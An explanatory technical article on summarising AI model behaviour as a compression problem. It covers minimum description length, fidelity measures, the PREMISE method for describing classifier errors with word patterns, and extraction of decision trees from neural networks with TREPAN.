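# Description length versus fidelity in summaries of model behaviour

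## Describing a model's behaviour as a compression problem

A behaviour description is any text, rule set, program or set of examples from which a reader can predict what an AI model will output. For example, an auditor might tell a regulator which loan applications a scoring model rejects, or a researcher might report which questions a chatbot declines to answer. A short description of a complicated model is often inaccurate, and an accurate one is often long. Analysts can study this trade-off by treating the description as a compressed version of the behaviour. They count the bits in the description and the extra bits a reader would need to correct its mistakes. Statisticians have used this approach, called the minimum description length (MDL) principle, since the late 1970s to choose between competing explanations of data.

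The person describing a model may be unable to see its inner workings. A model is a black box when people study it only through its inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access similarly and adds that outside assessors of advanced AI systems often get nothing more. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with black-box access can sometimes also read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but they cannot examine its internals.

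A model's outputs can be worth studying even when its internals are open to inspection. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) point out that techniques for inspecting one kind of neural network tend to become obsolete when that kind is replaced. Researchers had built tools to visualise the gates inside recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model, but those tools were of no use on the transformers that replaced these networks. A test of how a model responds to given inputs still works on later kinds of model. Such a test doesn't explain the mechanism, though, and two models with quite different internals may share one behaviour description.

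Every description also has a format, such as English prose, if-then rules, program code or exemplars (actual inputs paired with the model's outputs). Description length is the size of the description in that format. If the writer and reader have agreed on a code, they can measure it in bits. Otherwise, they count words, rules, nodes or characters.

### Fidelity and the choice of inputs

Fidelity is how often predictions from the description match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) separates it from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but it relied on words such as "Posting",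 which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A description that left the word out because it has nothing to do with religion would be less faithful to the classifier, even though it would describe a more sensible way to sort the posts.

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers. Suppose a model answers 900 requests out of 1,000 and refuses the rest. The description "it always answers" has a fidelity of 90% on the whole set but 0% on the refusals, which are probably what the reader wanted to know about. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, reports that some researchers address such imbalances by computing fidelity separately for each class of output.

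The same trouble arises when the inputs differ in kind. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a test of a linear surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate a neural network) on Californian housing data. The surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 on both ordinary and high-income inputs, but it fell to 0.289 in the low-income tail, where the network's behaviour was highly nonlinear. Quoting only the first figure would mislead a reader interested in poor districts. The surrogate also predicted the housing data clearly worse than the network on ordinary inputs but better on high-income ones, even though its fidelity was nearly the same on both.

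A description of a language model can be judged on a very wide range of input distributions. Holtzman and colleagues contrast the inputs a model receives in use with a uniform distribution over every input it could accept. A description that did well on the uniform distribution would have to predict how the model responds to gibberish, which makes up most strings of characters. That might interest someone trying to fully reverse-engineer the model, but for most other readers the description should be judged on the inputs people actually send.

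### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle goes back to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 paper "Modeling by shortest data description". *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, names a 2007 textbook by Peter Grünwald as the work that many treat as the main reference. Grünwald's earlier *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of them. It compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly nothing much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. The third has about four zeros to every one and no other visible order, and a code that uses this imbalance can shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits.

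The observation becomes a method if we imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the same list of inputs to a model. Only the sender has seen the model's outputs, and the sender must convey them exactly in as few bits as possible. The two agree beforehand on a language for descriptions and a code for corrections.

1. The sender picks a description H and transmits it, at a cost of L(H) bits.
2. The receiver applies H to every input and obtains a list of predicted outputs.
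3. The sender transmits the corrections that turn this list into the actual outputs D, at a cost of L(D|H) bits.

The best description under MDL is the one with the smallest sum L(H) + L(D|H), the length of the description plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the behaviour from it. A very elaborate description shortens the corrections but is itself long, and a trivial one does the reverse. The corrections encode the residual, the part of the behaviour that the description fails to predict. Grünwald follows Rissanen in treating noise as nothing more than this residual. On this view, calling a model's behaviour noisy means that the current description does not compress it, though a different one might.

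Corrections have a price because the receiver does not know where they fall. If an event has probability p, the most economical code spends −log₂ p bits on it, so that common events are cheap and rare ones dear. For a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a prediction is wrong, the average cost per case is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is one bit when p is a half and approaches zero as errors become very rare.

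The sender and receiver must agree on a code before anyone looks at the outputs. Otherwise the sender could reserve the single digit 1 for the outputs that occurred, and so describe anything in one bit. Even an honest agreement leaves some freedom in the choice of code, which Grünwald regards as the weak point of the method because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. This freedom is limited because, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out, at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a code that shortens some descriptions must lengthen others. Still, bit counts from different codes are not comparable without further argument, and changing the format usually changes the code.

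Statisticians have moved on from this simple two-part code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls it "generally suboptimal" among the codes now in use, and turns to one in which the sender never writes out the model's parameters. Grünwald and Roos (2019) cover the developments since 2007 in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. The two-part code's one remaining advantage for describing behaviour is that a person might be able to read its first part.

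### A worked example with refusals

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests and refuses 100 of them. If the sender gives no rule for predicting refusals, each refusal has probability 0.1 and takes 3.32 bits to encode, and each answer takes 0.15 bits. The whole list of outcomes takes about 469 bits.

Suppose the sender now states one rule, that the chatbot refuses requests that mention weapons or poisons. If both parties have the same numbered list of 32,768 words, naming one word takes 15 bits and naming two takes 30. The rule gets 20 requests wrong, an error rate of 2%. The entropy at that rate is 0.141 bits per request, so the corrections take 141 bits and the total is 171, a saving many times the length of the rule.

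Adding four more rules lengthens the description by 120 bits, to 150, and cuts the errors to 5. Correcting those errors takes 45 bits, 96 fewer than with the single rule. The total is 195 bits, which is 24 more than with the single rule. With 10,000 requests and the same error rates, the five-rule description has the shorter total.

| Description | Length (bits) | Fidelity | Corrections for 1,000 requests (bits) | Total (bits) | Corrections for 10,000 requests (bits) | Total (bits) |
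|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 90% | 469 | 469 | 4,690 | 4,690 |
| One rule | 30 | 98% | 141 | 171 | 1,414 | 1,444 |
| Five rules | 150 | 99.5% | 45 | 195 | 454 | 604 |

The sender pays for the rules once, while the corrections grow with every request. With fewer than about 92 requests it is cheapest to send no rule. From there to about 1,250 the single rule is best, and beyond that the five rules are. (The receiver also has to know how many corrections to expect. That number costs some 10 bits for 1,000 requests, whichever description the sender chose, so it does not alter the ranking.)

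A sender might also describe the chatbot by listing the 100 refused requests. The list would take about 464 bits, barely fewer than with no rule, and it wouldn't help predict whether the chatbot would refuse request 1,001.

The best length for a summary of a model's behaviour therefore depends on how much behaviour the summary must cover. Grünwald makes the same point with a statistical example, in which data follow an exponential curve but an analyst can describe them only with polynomials. As the data accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree, because the extra terms now shorten the description of the data by more than they add to the description of the polynomial. He adds that preferring short descriptions of small samples is a strategy and doesn't imply a belief that the world is simple. In the refusal example, only the number of requests changed. If the new requests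 also covered new subjects, the old rules would probably produce more errors, which would strengthen the case for adding rules.

Real refusals are less regular. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, put questions from the website Quora to ChatGPT and labelled the responses by hand. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of those that Quora had marked as insincere. They then trained classifiers on 10,000 further machine-labelled questions to predict refusal from the question alone. The best classifier, based on Google's language model BERT, was right on 75.9% of the 985 questions in the hand-labelled test set. This is a modest gain over always predicting compliance, which would have been right roughly 69% of the time, given that about 60% of the sample was insincere. The information needed to correct the predictions falls from about 0.89 bits per question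 to 0.80.

A logistic regression on words and short phrases, a far smaller model than BERT, reached 73.9%. Its weights are easy to read. Plural names of groups such as "girls" or "muslims", the word "trump" and the adjective "stupid" pointed towards refusal, and "what are" pointed towards compliance. The task was difficult partly because ChatGPT's responses lay on a continuum from compliance to refusal. Some answered a different, more acceptable question, and some answered with a disclaimer. Reuter and Schulze sorted the responses into eight types and reduced these to two classes, leaving out a few responses. Anyone who counts bits must first make a similar decision about which differences between outputs matter.

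### Putting a weight on the corrections

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a function that takes the same inputs as the model and returns a prediction about some feature of the output. The feature might be whether a language model's text will get stuck in a repetitive loop, or the probability that an image generator's picture contains a dog. They measure how much such a function explains by mutual information, which is the entropy of the model's outputs minus the entropy that remains once the prediction is known.

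They then ask for behaviours that are explanatory and also simple to describe. A first attempt adds the length of the description to the cost of encoding the model's outputs on all possible inputs. They reject it, because most of what a generative model could produce is very improbable and nobody needs to encode it. Their preferred objective is to find the behaviour B that minimises

|C(B)| + α H(M | B).

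Here |C(B)| is the length of B in bits under an agreed code C. H(M | B) is the conditional entropy of the model's outputs given the description. This is the average residual per input over the inputs the analyst has chosen. The weight α sets how much a bit of residual counts relative to a bit of description.

The length term penalises using a model as its own description. If a model always gives the same output to the same input, the model itself is a description with perfect fidelity that requires no analysis, which Holtzman and colleagues call a "degenerate behavior". It leaves no residual, but the reader learns nothing from it, because the only way to predict an output is to run the model. A copy of a model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each also takes 16 billion bits, compared with 150 for the five rules.

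In the refusal example, the entropy term is an average per request, so α is in effect the number of requests to cover. Setting α to 1,000 gives the first column of totals in the table, and setting it to 10,000 gives the second. Holtzman and colleagues likewise suggest larger values when there are many outputs to account for. But if α exceeded about 350 billion, the objective would favour the 16-billion-bit copy, which it was meant to exclude, over the five rules. Holtzman and colleagues also look for regularities from which people can form new hypotheses about the model, and no term in the formula measures whether a description provides such regularities.

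Some of the residual may be impossible to capture in any description. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so even an exact copy cannot be used to predict which output will come next. Reuter and Schulze expected a limit of this kind on how accurately ChatGPT's refusals can be predicted, though they doubted their classifiers had reached it.

Other researchers arrived at a similar objective without the coding theory. Ribeiro and colleagues devised LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions of a black box. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple model g to the responses. The choice of g minimises

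unfaithfulness(g) + complexity(g),

where unfaithfulness is the squared difference between g and the black box, weighted towards inputs close to the original. Complexity may be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues impose a flat limit: an explanation may use up to K words at no charge, and any more make its complexity infinite.

Unlike the two parts of an MDL code, these two terms have no common unit, so squared error and a word count cannot be added until someone decides how much error one word is worth. Ribeiro and colleagues set this trade-off through K, which they hold constant and leave others to tune. They also limit their claim to the neighbourhood of one input. In their view, an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model (and for some models even the shortest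 complete description is too long to read). Local fidelity is easier to achieve, but features that matter near one input may not matter across the whole range of inputs.

### The length–fidelity curve

An MDL calculation selects one description, but for many purposes it is more useful to see all the candidates at once. The length–fidelity curve shows the best fidelity a description can reach at each length, for a given model, format and set of inputs. If the rules in the refusal example are the best of their size, the curve passes through 90% at zero bits, 98% at 30 bits and 99.5% at 150 bits. In 1973, Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a related curve that shows how narrowly the best model within a given complexity limit can pin down the data.

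The curve never falls, because a writer allowed more bits can still use the shorter description. It often climbs steeply and then flattens. Here, the first 30 bits add eight percentage points and the next 120 add one and a half. The percentages understate the later gain, because going from 98% to 99.5% cuts the number of errors by three quarters and the residual by about two thirds. Whether that is worth 120 bits depends on the number of requests.

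The same model can have very different curves in different description formats. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request whenever it has an odd number of characters. A list of forbidden words, however long, would predict its refusals on new requests little better than chance, but one line of code would predict them all. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is complicated, because the format may be unable to express the pattern.

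In practice, researchers don't know the true curve. As Grünwald notes, no program can find the shortest description of every data set in a general-purpose language, and even in restricted formats the search is often too large to complete. Researchers publish the best descriptions they found, so their points lie on or below the curve, and a better search may raise them. Fidelity also needs to be measured on fresh inputs, because a long enough rule set can reach perfect fidelity on the requests its author has seen by treating each one as a special case. Similarly, a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through every point on a graph but predict the next one badly.

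### Bits and reader effort

None of these measures captures how hard a description is to use. Reader effort is the time a person needs and the errors they make, or the computation a machine needs, when predicting outputs from a description. It can differ widely from length. Grünwald mentions the digits of π, which a very short program generates to any number of places. The program describes the digits perfectly, but a person with a pencil would need a long time to get the thousandth digit from it.

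Guidotti and colleagues observed in 2018 that an explanation should depend on how much time the user has. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than a bank officer considering a loan. None of the work they surveyed had measured how long people took to understand an explanation. Researchers used size as a proxy, measured by the number of rules, the number of conditions or the depth of a tree. Later experiments timed people on longer and shorter rule sets.

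*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a machine reader's limits into the two-part code. It considers only programs that finish within a fixed time, and chooses the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected length of the corrections. What counts as structure then depends on the reader. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator can be described very briefly by giving the generator and its seed, but it looks almost entirely random to a reader who lacks the seed and has limited computing time. The chosen program also typically gets longer as the dataset grows, as the list of rules did in the refusal example.

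Their discussion of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is the most relevant to summaries of behaviour. A reader with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, because they can simulate everything else. A reader with less computing power would find a longer description more useful, one that covers the kinds of object that form on the grid and how each of them moves. The time limit in this work applies to computers and is only a rough proxy for human patience or skill.

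Researchers can directly measure how useful a description is to readers by asking them to predict the model's behaviour from it. They call the result simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase test in which readers, both people and language models, predict a model's behaviour first without its explanation and then with it. The first phase provides a baseline, since readers also draw on their own knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies this knowledge as a particular problem when the reader is a language model, which may predict the right output without using the explanation. A high score would then reflect the reader's abilities more than the quality of the description.

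People also bring knowledge, which is why they accept descriptions that an MDL calculation would reject. The rule about weapons and poisons took 30 bits as two entries in a numbered list of words. In English it might read, "The model refuses requests that mention weapons or poisons." That sentence has 59 characters, or 472 bits at eight bits each. Almost any human reader would prefer it, even though it takes slightly more bits than it took to send all 1,000 outputs with no rule.

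## Word patterns chosen by description length to describe a classifier's errors

Some summaries of a model cover only whether its answers are right. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduced PREMISE, a program that describes a language classifier's mistakes with small groups of words and uses minimum description length to decide which groups to report. If a model that answers questions about pictures often fails when a question contains "how" and "many", PREMISE may report that pair, and a developer can guess that the model has trouble counting.

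### From questions to word patterns

PREMISE needs a list of inputs and a record of which ones the classifier got wrong. It reduces each input to the set of words in it, ignoring their order and any repetition. It doesn't need to query the classifier, so it works on any black-box classifier whose answers someone has already checked.

A pattern is a condition on this set of words. The simplest patterns require several words to occur together, such as "how" and "many". A pattern can also list alternatives, exactly one of which must occur. For example, one pattern PREMISE found requires "what" together with "color", "colors" or "colour". PREMISE looks for alternatives only among a word's five nearest neighbours in word embeddings, which are numerical representations that place related words close together.

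A word can be common among a classifier's errors without helping a developer understand them. If half the questions are about ducks, "ducks" will be as common in the questions the classifier gets right as in those it gets wrong. PREMISE looks for patterns that are clearly more frequent in one group than in the other.

### What a pattern costs and what it saves

PREMISE uses a two-part code, but with an unusual division of knowledge. The receiver already knows which inputs the classifier got wrong, and the sender transmits the words of the inputs. (For a single word the direction makes no difference. Knowing the errors saves as many bits on the word as knowing the word would save on the errors.)

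With no patterns, the sender takes each word in turn and points out which inputs contain it. If k inputs out of n do, this costs log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. With a pattern, the sender points out the inputs that match it, separately among the n₋ wrong and the n₊ right ones. This costs

log₂ C(n₋, k₋) + log₂ C(n₊, k₊)

bits, where k₋ and k₊ count the matches on each side. The sender then transmits whatever occurrences of the individual words the pattern did not cover. The more lopsided the matches, the fewer bits they take.

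Describing the pattern itself also takes bits. The sender must state how many clauses it has and which words they contain, and must add further bits, called the parametric complexity, because the receiver doesn't know the counts. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) approximates the parametric complexity as ½ log₂(πn/2) bits for n inputs. A pattern enters the description only if it saves more bits than it adds.

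In an invented example, a classifier answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the vocabulary has 1,024 words. "How" occurs in 100 questions and "many" in 70. They occur together in 60, of which the classifier gets 45 wrong.

| Part of the message | Without the pattern (bits) | With the pattern (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern itself | 0 | 43 |
| Questions with both words | 0 | 254 |
| "How" (all, or those left over) | 464 | 238 |
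| "Many" (all, or those left over) | 362 | 78 |
| Total | 826 | 613 |

The pattern takes 43 bits to describe, 20 of them for naming two words, and saves 256 bits on the data. However, only 69 of the bits saved come from its link with the errors. The other 187 are saved because "how" and "many" tend to occur together, so sending them as a pair takes fewer bits whatever the classifier does. If the classifier had got only 12 of the 60 questions wrong, its normal error rate, the pattern would still shorten the message by about 147 bits.

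PREMISE therefore also runs Fisher's exact test on each candidate, which gives the probability of so uneven a split between right and wrong answers if the pattern had no connection with them. It discards candidates for which this probability is 1% or more. In one set of tests with known patterns, PREMISE scored above 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 with this filter, but only 0.3 to 0.4 using description length alone. The bits saved on ordinary word pairs probably explain part of the drop.

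### The search

There are far too many possible pattern sets to check them all, so PREMISE builds one step by step, starting with single words. In each round it tries splitting a word's occurrences by right and wrong answers, pairing two words, adding a word to an existing pattern, or merging two patterns. It skips combinations whose words rarely occur together. It then calculates how much each remaining candidate would shorten the message, and accepts the one that shortens it most among those that pass Fisher's test. A merged pattern replaces the patterns it came from. The search stops when no candidate shortens the message.

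This procedure can miss the best set because it never undoes a step that looked good at the time. It is fairly quick, though. PREMISE took less than 20 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor for each collection of about 26,000 to 28,000 questions.

### How far the choice depends on the code

PREMISE would keep the pair "how" and "many" under almost any reasonable change to the code, but it might not keep weaker patterns. Suppose that, in the same invented data, the word "left" occurs in 40 questions and the classifier gets 25 of them wrong, an error rate of 62.5% against 20% overall. The pattern "left" saves 29 bits and takes 26 to describe, so PREMISE narrowly includes it. If the vocabulary had 23,000 words, each word would take more bits to name and the pattern would take about 33 bits to describe. PREMISE would then leave it out, even though the classifier's behaviour on these questions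 would be the same.

The formula for parametric complexity also matters. Boullé and colleagues compare several codes for a string of yes-or-no values. One of them, the enumerative code, encodes the number of "yes" values and then the string's position in a list of all strings with that number. Encoding the position takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, which is the term PREMISE uses. They show that the matching complexity term is log₂(n + 1), which for long strings is about twice ½ log₂(πn/2). The smaller complexity term comes from a different code, normalised maximum likelihood, which uses more bits for the data. As published, PREMISE's formulas combine the smaller part of each code. With the enumerative code's own complexity term, every pattern in the example would need about 8 more bits, and "left" would again drop out.

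*The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* tolerates such flaws because nobody will ever send the message, and making the code decodable would often change the results very little. The survey warns that designing a code by hand lets its author give favoured patterns shorter encodings, which invites the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale". Hedderich and colleagues did not run PREMISE under a second code, so it is unclear how many of the patterns they found are near the threshold.

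Grünwald explains that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. This doesn't remove the problem here, because a language of word patterns is not general-purpose, and even if it were, the constant could be large compared with a few thousand inputs.

The survey also advises against ranking methods by how much they compress, since anyone could rank first by designing a code that uses so many bits for single words that any pattern seems to save a lot.

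### Recovering planted patterns

Hedderich and colleagues used artificial datasets in which they had planted patterns of two to five words. Each dataset had 10,000 inputs and usually a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each pattern appeared in about 150 inputs, with 90% of them in the same group, either correctly classified or misclassified. The researchers then varied the vocabulary size, the share of errors, the strength of the link between the patterns and the errors, and the amount of noise.

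The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported patterns that are real with the share of real patterns reported. They also gave partial credit, because most rival methods recovered only fragments of the patterns. Even with partial credit, two established programs for finding unusual subgroups mostly scored below 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, while PREMISE scored close to 1. The researchers had also given the rivals the maximum length of the planted patterns.

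They repeated the test on more realistic text by inserting 12 patterns into about 3,400 English sentences. PREMISE again scored above 0.92, and close to 0.9 when the patterns included clauses of alternatives. These are strong results, but all the inserted patterns were of a kind that PREMISE can express, and the patterns in a real classifier's errors may not be.

### Questions about pictures

The first real test used two models that answer questions about pictures. Visual7W's model, from 2016, chose the right answer out of four 54% of the time. LXMERT, from 2019, was right about 70% of the time. Hedderich and colleagues ran PREMISE and eight other methods on the questions.

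| Method | Patterns for Visual7W | Patterns for LXMERT | Average words per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMISE | 55 | 75 | 3.4 and 2.7 |
| Decision tree | 4,309 | 3,371 | 3.6 and 2.7 |
| SPuManTE (significance testing) | 575 | 951 | 2.9 and 3.9 |
| Subgroup discovery | 100 (set by user) | 100 (set by user) | 2.3 and 2.5 |
| CLASSY (rule lists) | 19 | 36 | 1.3 and 1.3 |
| Cortana (subgroups) | 15 | 2 | 2.3 and 3.0 |
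| C-SALT (matrix factorisation) | 10 | 11 | 3.9 and 4.2 |
| RIPPER (rules) | 0 | 3 | none and 3.0 |
| GRAB (rules) | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

CLASSY, which also selects rules by MDL but with a different code and language, found about a third as many patterns for Visual7W as PREMISE did, most of them single words. Hedderich and colleagues preferred PREMISE's list because it covered more kinds of error with little repetition, whereas the subgroup method often returned ten or more versions of the same problem. These judgements are about readability. Hedderich and colleagues did not measure how well any of the lists predicts errors on new questions, so we know the length of PREMISE's list here but not its fidelity.

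Of the 55 patterns for Visual7W, 29 pointed to wrong answers and 26 to right ones. The wrong answers clustered around counting, colours, positions and reading signs. For LXMERT, PREMISE again found "how" and "many" but nothing about colours or positions, which suggests that the newer model handled these better. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) note that other researchers had already found the counting problem by hand, which gives the method some independent support.

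Some of the patterns for right answers exposed faults in the test. The answer to questions with "who", "took" and a word such as "photo" was nearly always "photographer", even though these questions look difficult. Questions about the time on a clock usually had "UNK", a placeholder for words outside the model's vocabulary, as the correct answer, so the model got credit for choosing a non-answer.

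### Names in unfamiliar text

The second test used a classifier for named-entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. The classifier had an F1 of 0.93 on CoNLL03, the news collection its developers had trained it on, but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, a broader collection. PREMISE took up to four hours to describe the errors in 16,000 OntoNotes sentences and produced 190 patterns. Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time, took several days on a graphics processor and produced about 4,100 patterns, many of them redundant.

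Several of the 190 patterns had little to do with the classifier's skill. One consisted of the codes that OntoNotes uses for round brackets, a sign that the text in the two collections was prepared differently. "Wall" and "Street" pointed to a difference in what counts as a name. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" appeared in Bible passages where nobody had marked the names, so finding them counted as an error.

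Hedderich and colleagues then used the patterns to repair the classifier. They took the 50 patterns that saved the most bits, collected up to five training sentences for each, and trained the classifier further on these 240 sentences. Its F1 rose to an average of 0.67 over 20 repetitions, but only to 0.62 with sentences picked at random. The patterns therefore led to more useful training data. A tougher comparison, with sentences picked at random from the classifier's mistakes, would have shown whether the patterns add anything to a plain list of errors.

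### What the restriction to errors and words leaves out

PREMISE describes only errors, so it has to account for just one yes-or-no fact per input, whatever the classifier's output looks like. However, the method requires knowing the right answers, and the reader learns where the model fails but not what it outputs instead. The Bible passages also show that an "error" is any output that differs from the label, which may itself be wrong.

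The patterns aren't a full prediction rule either. A question can match one pattern associated with errors and another associated with right answers, and PREMISE does not specify which takes precedence. A reader who wanted to predict whether the classifier would get each question right would have to add a rule for resolving these conflicts.

Sets of words also leave out word order and repetition. PREMISE cannot distinguish "the dog left of the cat" from "the cat left of the dog", or a sentence that uses a word once from one that uses it ten times. It doesn't use the pictures either, so it couldn't find that a model fails on dark photographs unless the questions mentioned darkness. A short list of patterns may therefore mean that the errors are simple, or that most of them depend on something that sets of words don't capture.

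### Comparing outputs after a change

PREMISE can compare any two groups of texts. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to compare language model outputs from two prompts or two models, instead of inputs that a classifier got right and wrong. Their approach, Spotlight, gives the resulting patterns to a person, who then examines the texts.

They first tested PREMISE on texts with differences they had inserted. In one test, they changed the doctor's pronouns in short stories so that men made up half the doctors in one group and a larger share in the other. With 100 stories per group, PREMISE detected the difference when the larger share was 70% or more but missed it at 60%. The code makes this miss expected. If "she" occurs in 50 stories of one group and 40 of the other, splitting its occurrences saves only about 5 bits, fewer than it takes to add a pattern.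 With more stories, the same bias would save enough bits for PREMISE to report it.

Longer phrases were harder to find. When the researchers made formal emails informal, PREMISE's F1 was 0.37 and the other methods they could run scored zero. PREMISE lost points mainly for reporting incomplete phrases. For example, it reported "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" without the "I" and "you" of the original greeting, though a reader could easily recognise the greeting from those four words. With credit for partial matches, 90% of what PREMISE reported was real and it found 70% of the changes.

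Spotlight also found differences that nobody had planted. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote 500 stories about "a doctor", and the doctor was male in 132 of them. When the prompt named the doctor Smith, the doctor was male in 499. In a similar task, oatmeal breakfasts appeared in none of GPT-3.5-turbo's stories and in 61% of GPT-4o-mini's. The procedure doesn't depend on these models, which are now old.

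In a study with 50 people, fewer than 60% noticed a gender difference between two groups of ten short texts, and only 25% noticed that the crops differed between stories set in Kansas and Kenya. More participants noticed the differences when they were shown a pattern such as "maize" and "beans". However, the researchers chose one pattern they already knew was relevant. An actual run of the method can return many patterns, and the reader has to work out which ones matter.

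### Errors of newer language models

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes errors with short Python functions instead of sets of words. GPT-5.4-mini writes the functions, which recognise another model's faulty outputs. Unlike a set of words, a function can count, so one of them rejects any molecule whose formula contains a certain chemical group three or more times. It caught 25% of one model's invalid attempts.

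Their method, PALLA, keeps a function if it catches faulty outputs and almost never rejects valid ones that the model produces. It does not penalize length, but Kim and colleagues compared the full set of functions with the three most active ones, which gives two points on something like a length–fidelity curve.

| Task and model | Errors caught by all functions | Errors caught by the top three |
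|---|---|---|
| Code in MLIR, a compiler language (Qwen2.5-7B) | 74.2% | 51.7% |
| Molecules (Gemma3-12B) | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| TypeScript programs (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 99.3% | 75.2% |
| TypeScript programs (Qwen2.5-7B) | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| TypeScript programs (Gemma3-12B) | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The MLIR task had 20 functions, and the other 17 added only 22.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B's TypeScript mistakes were much more scattered, and three functions revealed little about them. The method failed for Gemma3-12B, which wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time and so left only 25 faulty programs to learn from.

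The functions are also specific to the model they describe. One rejects any TypeScript answer that begins with whitespace, because Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always fails when it starts that way. Gemma3-12B often begins valid programs with whitespace, so the same function would reject most of its correct answers.

Better models have fewer error patterns to summarise. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, then looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. The summary for the stronger model is shorter, but it leaves almost nine tenths of the errors unexplained.

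Stringham and colleagues also tested whether such summaries help people. Teaching participants a model's failure patterns helped them predict when it would be wrong. But it did not make the person and the model more accurate together, perhaps because someone who rightly distrusts an answer may still be unable to solve the problem.

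## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

Unlike PREMISE's word patterns, which show where a classifier tends to go wrong, a decision tree predicts the classifier's output on every input. It starts with a question about the input, such as whether a patient is over 50, and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. The questions are the tree's internal nodes and the predictions are its leaves. If every question has two answers, the tree has one more leaf than it has questions, so a tree of 31 nodes has 15 questions and 16 leaves.

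Researchers usually measure a tree's length by counting nodes. The effort of making one prediction depends more on depth, because the reader follows only one path. But someone who wants to know what the model does in general has to read the whole tree.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a program that fits a tree to a trained neural network. In their survey of methods that combine trees with neural networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) credit TREPAN as the first method to extract a tree from a network treated as a black box.

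An ordinary tree-learning program works from a fixed set of examples and their correct answers. TREPAN replaces the correct answers with the network's outputs, and it can query the network on new inputs whenever it needs more data.

1. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's outputs and starts with a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
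3. It generates inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, queries the network on them, and finds the question that best separates the network's outputs. It considers at least 1,000 inputs each time.
4. It replaces the leaf with this question and two new leaves. A new leaf is final if the network almost certainly gives the same output to nearly everything that reaches it.
5. It returns to step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

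The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get the wrong prediction there. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. The products are 2% and 3%, so TREPAN splits the second leaf. A leaf that 1% of inputs reach can't score above 0.01, so TREPAN may hit its size limit before splitting it, even if half the predictions there are wrong.

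TREPAN's trees can also use "m-of-n" tests, which check whether at least m of n listed conditions hold, such as whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms. Craven and Shavlik evaluated the program on four tasks, and these are its average results.

| Task | Fidelity | Questions | Conditions in those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
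| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |

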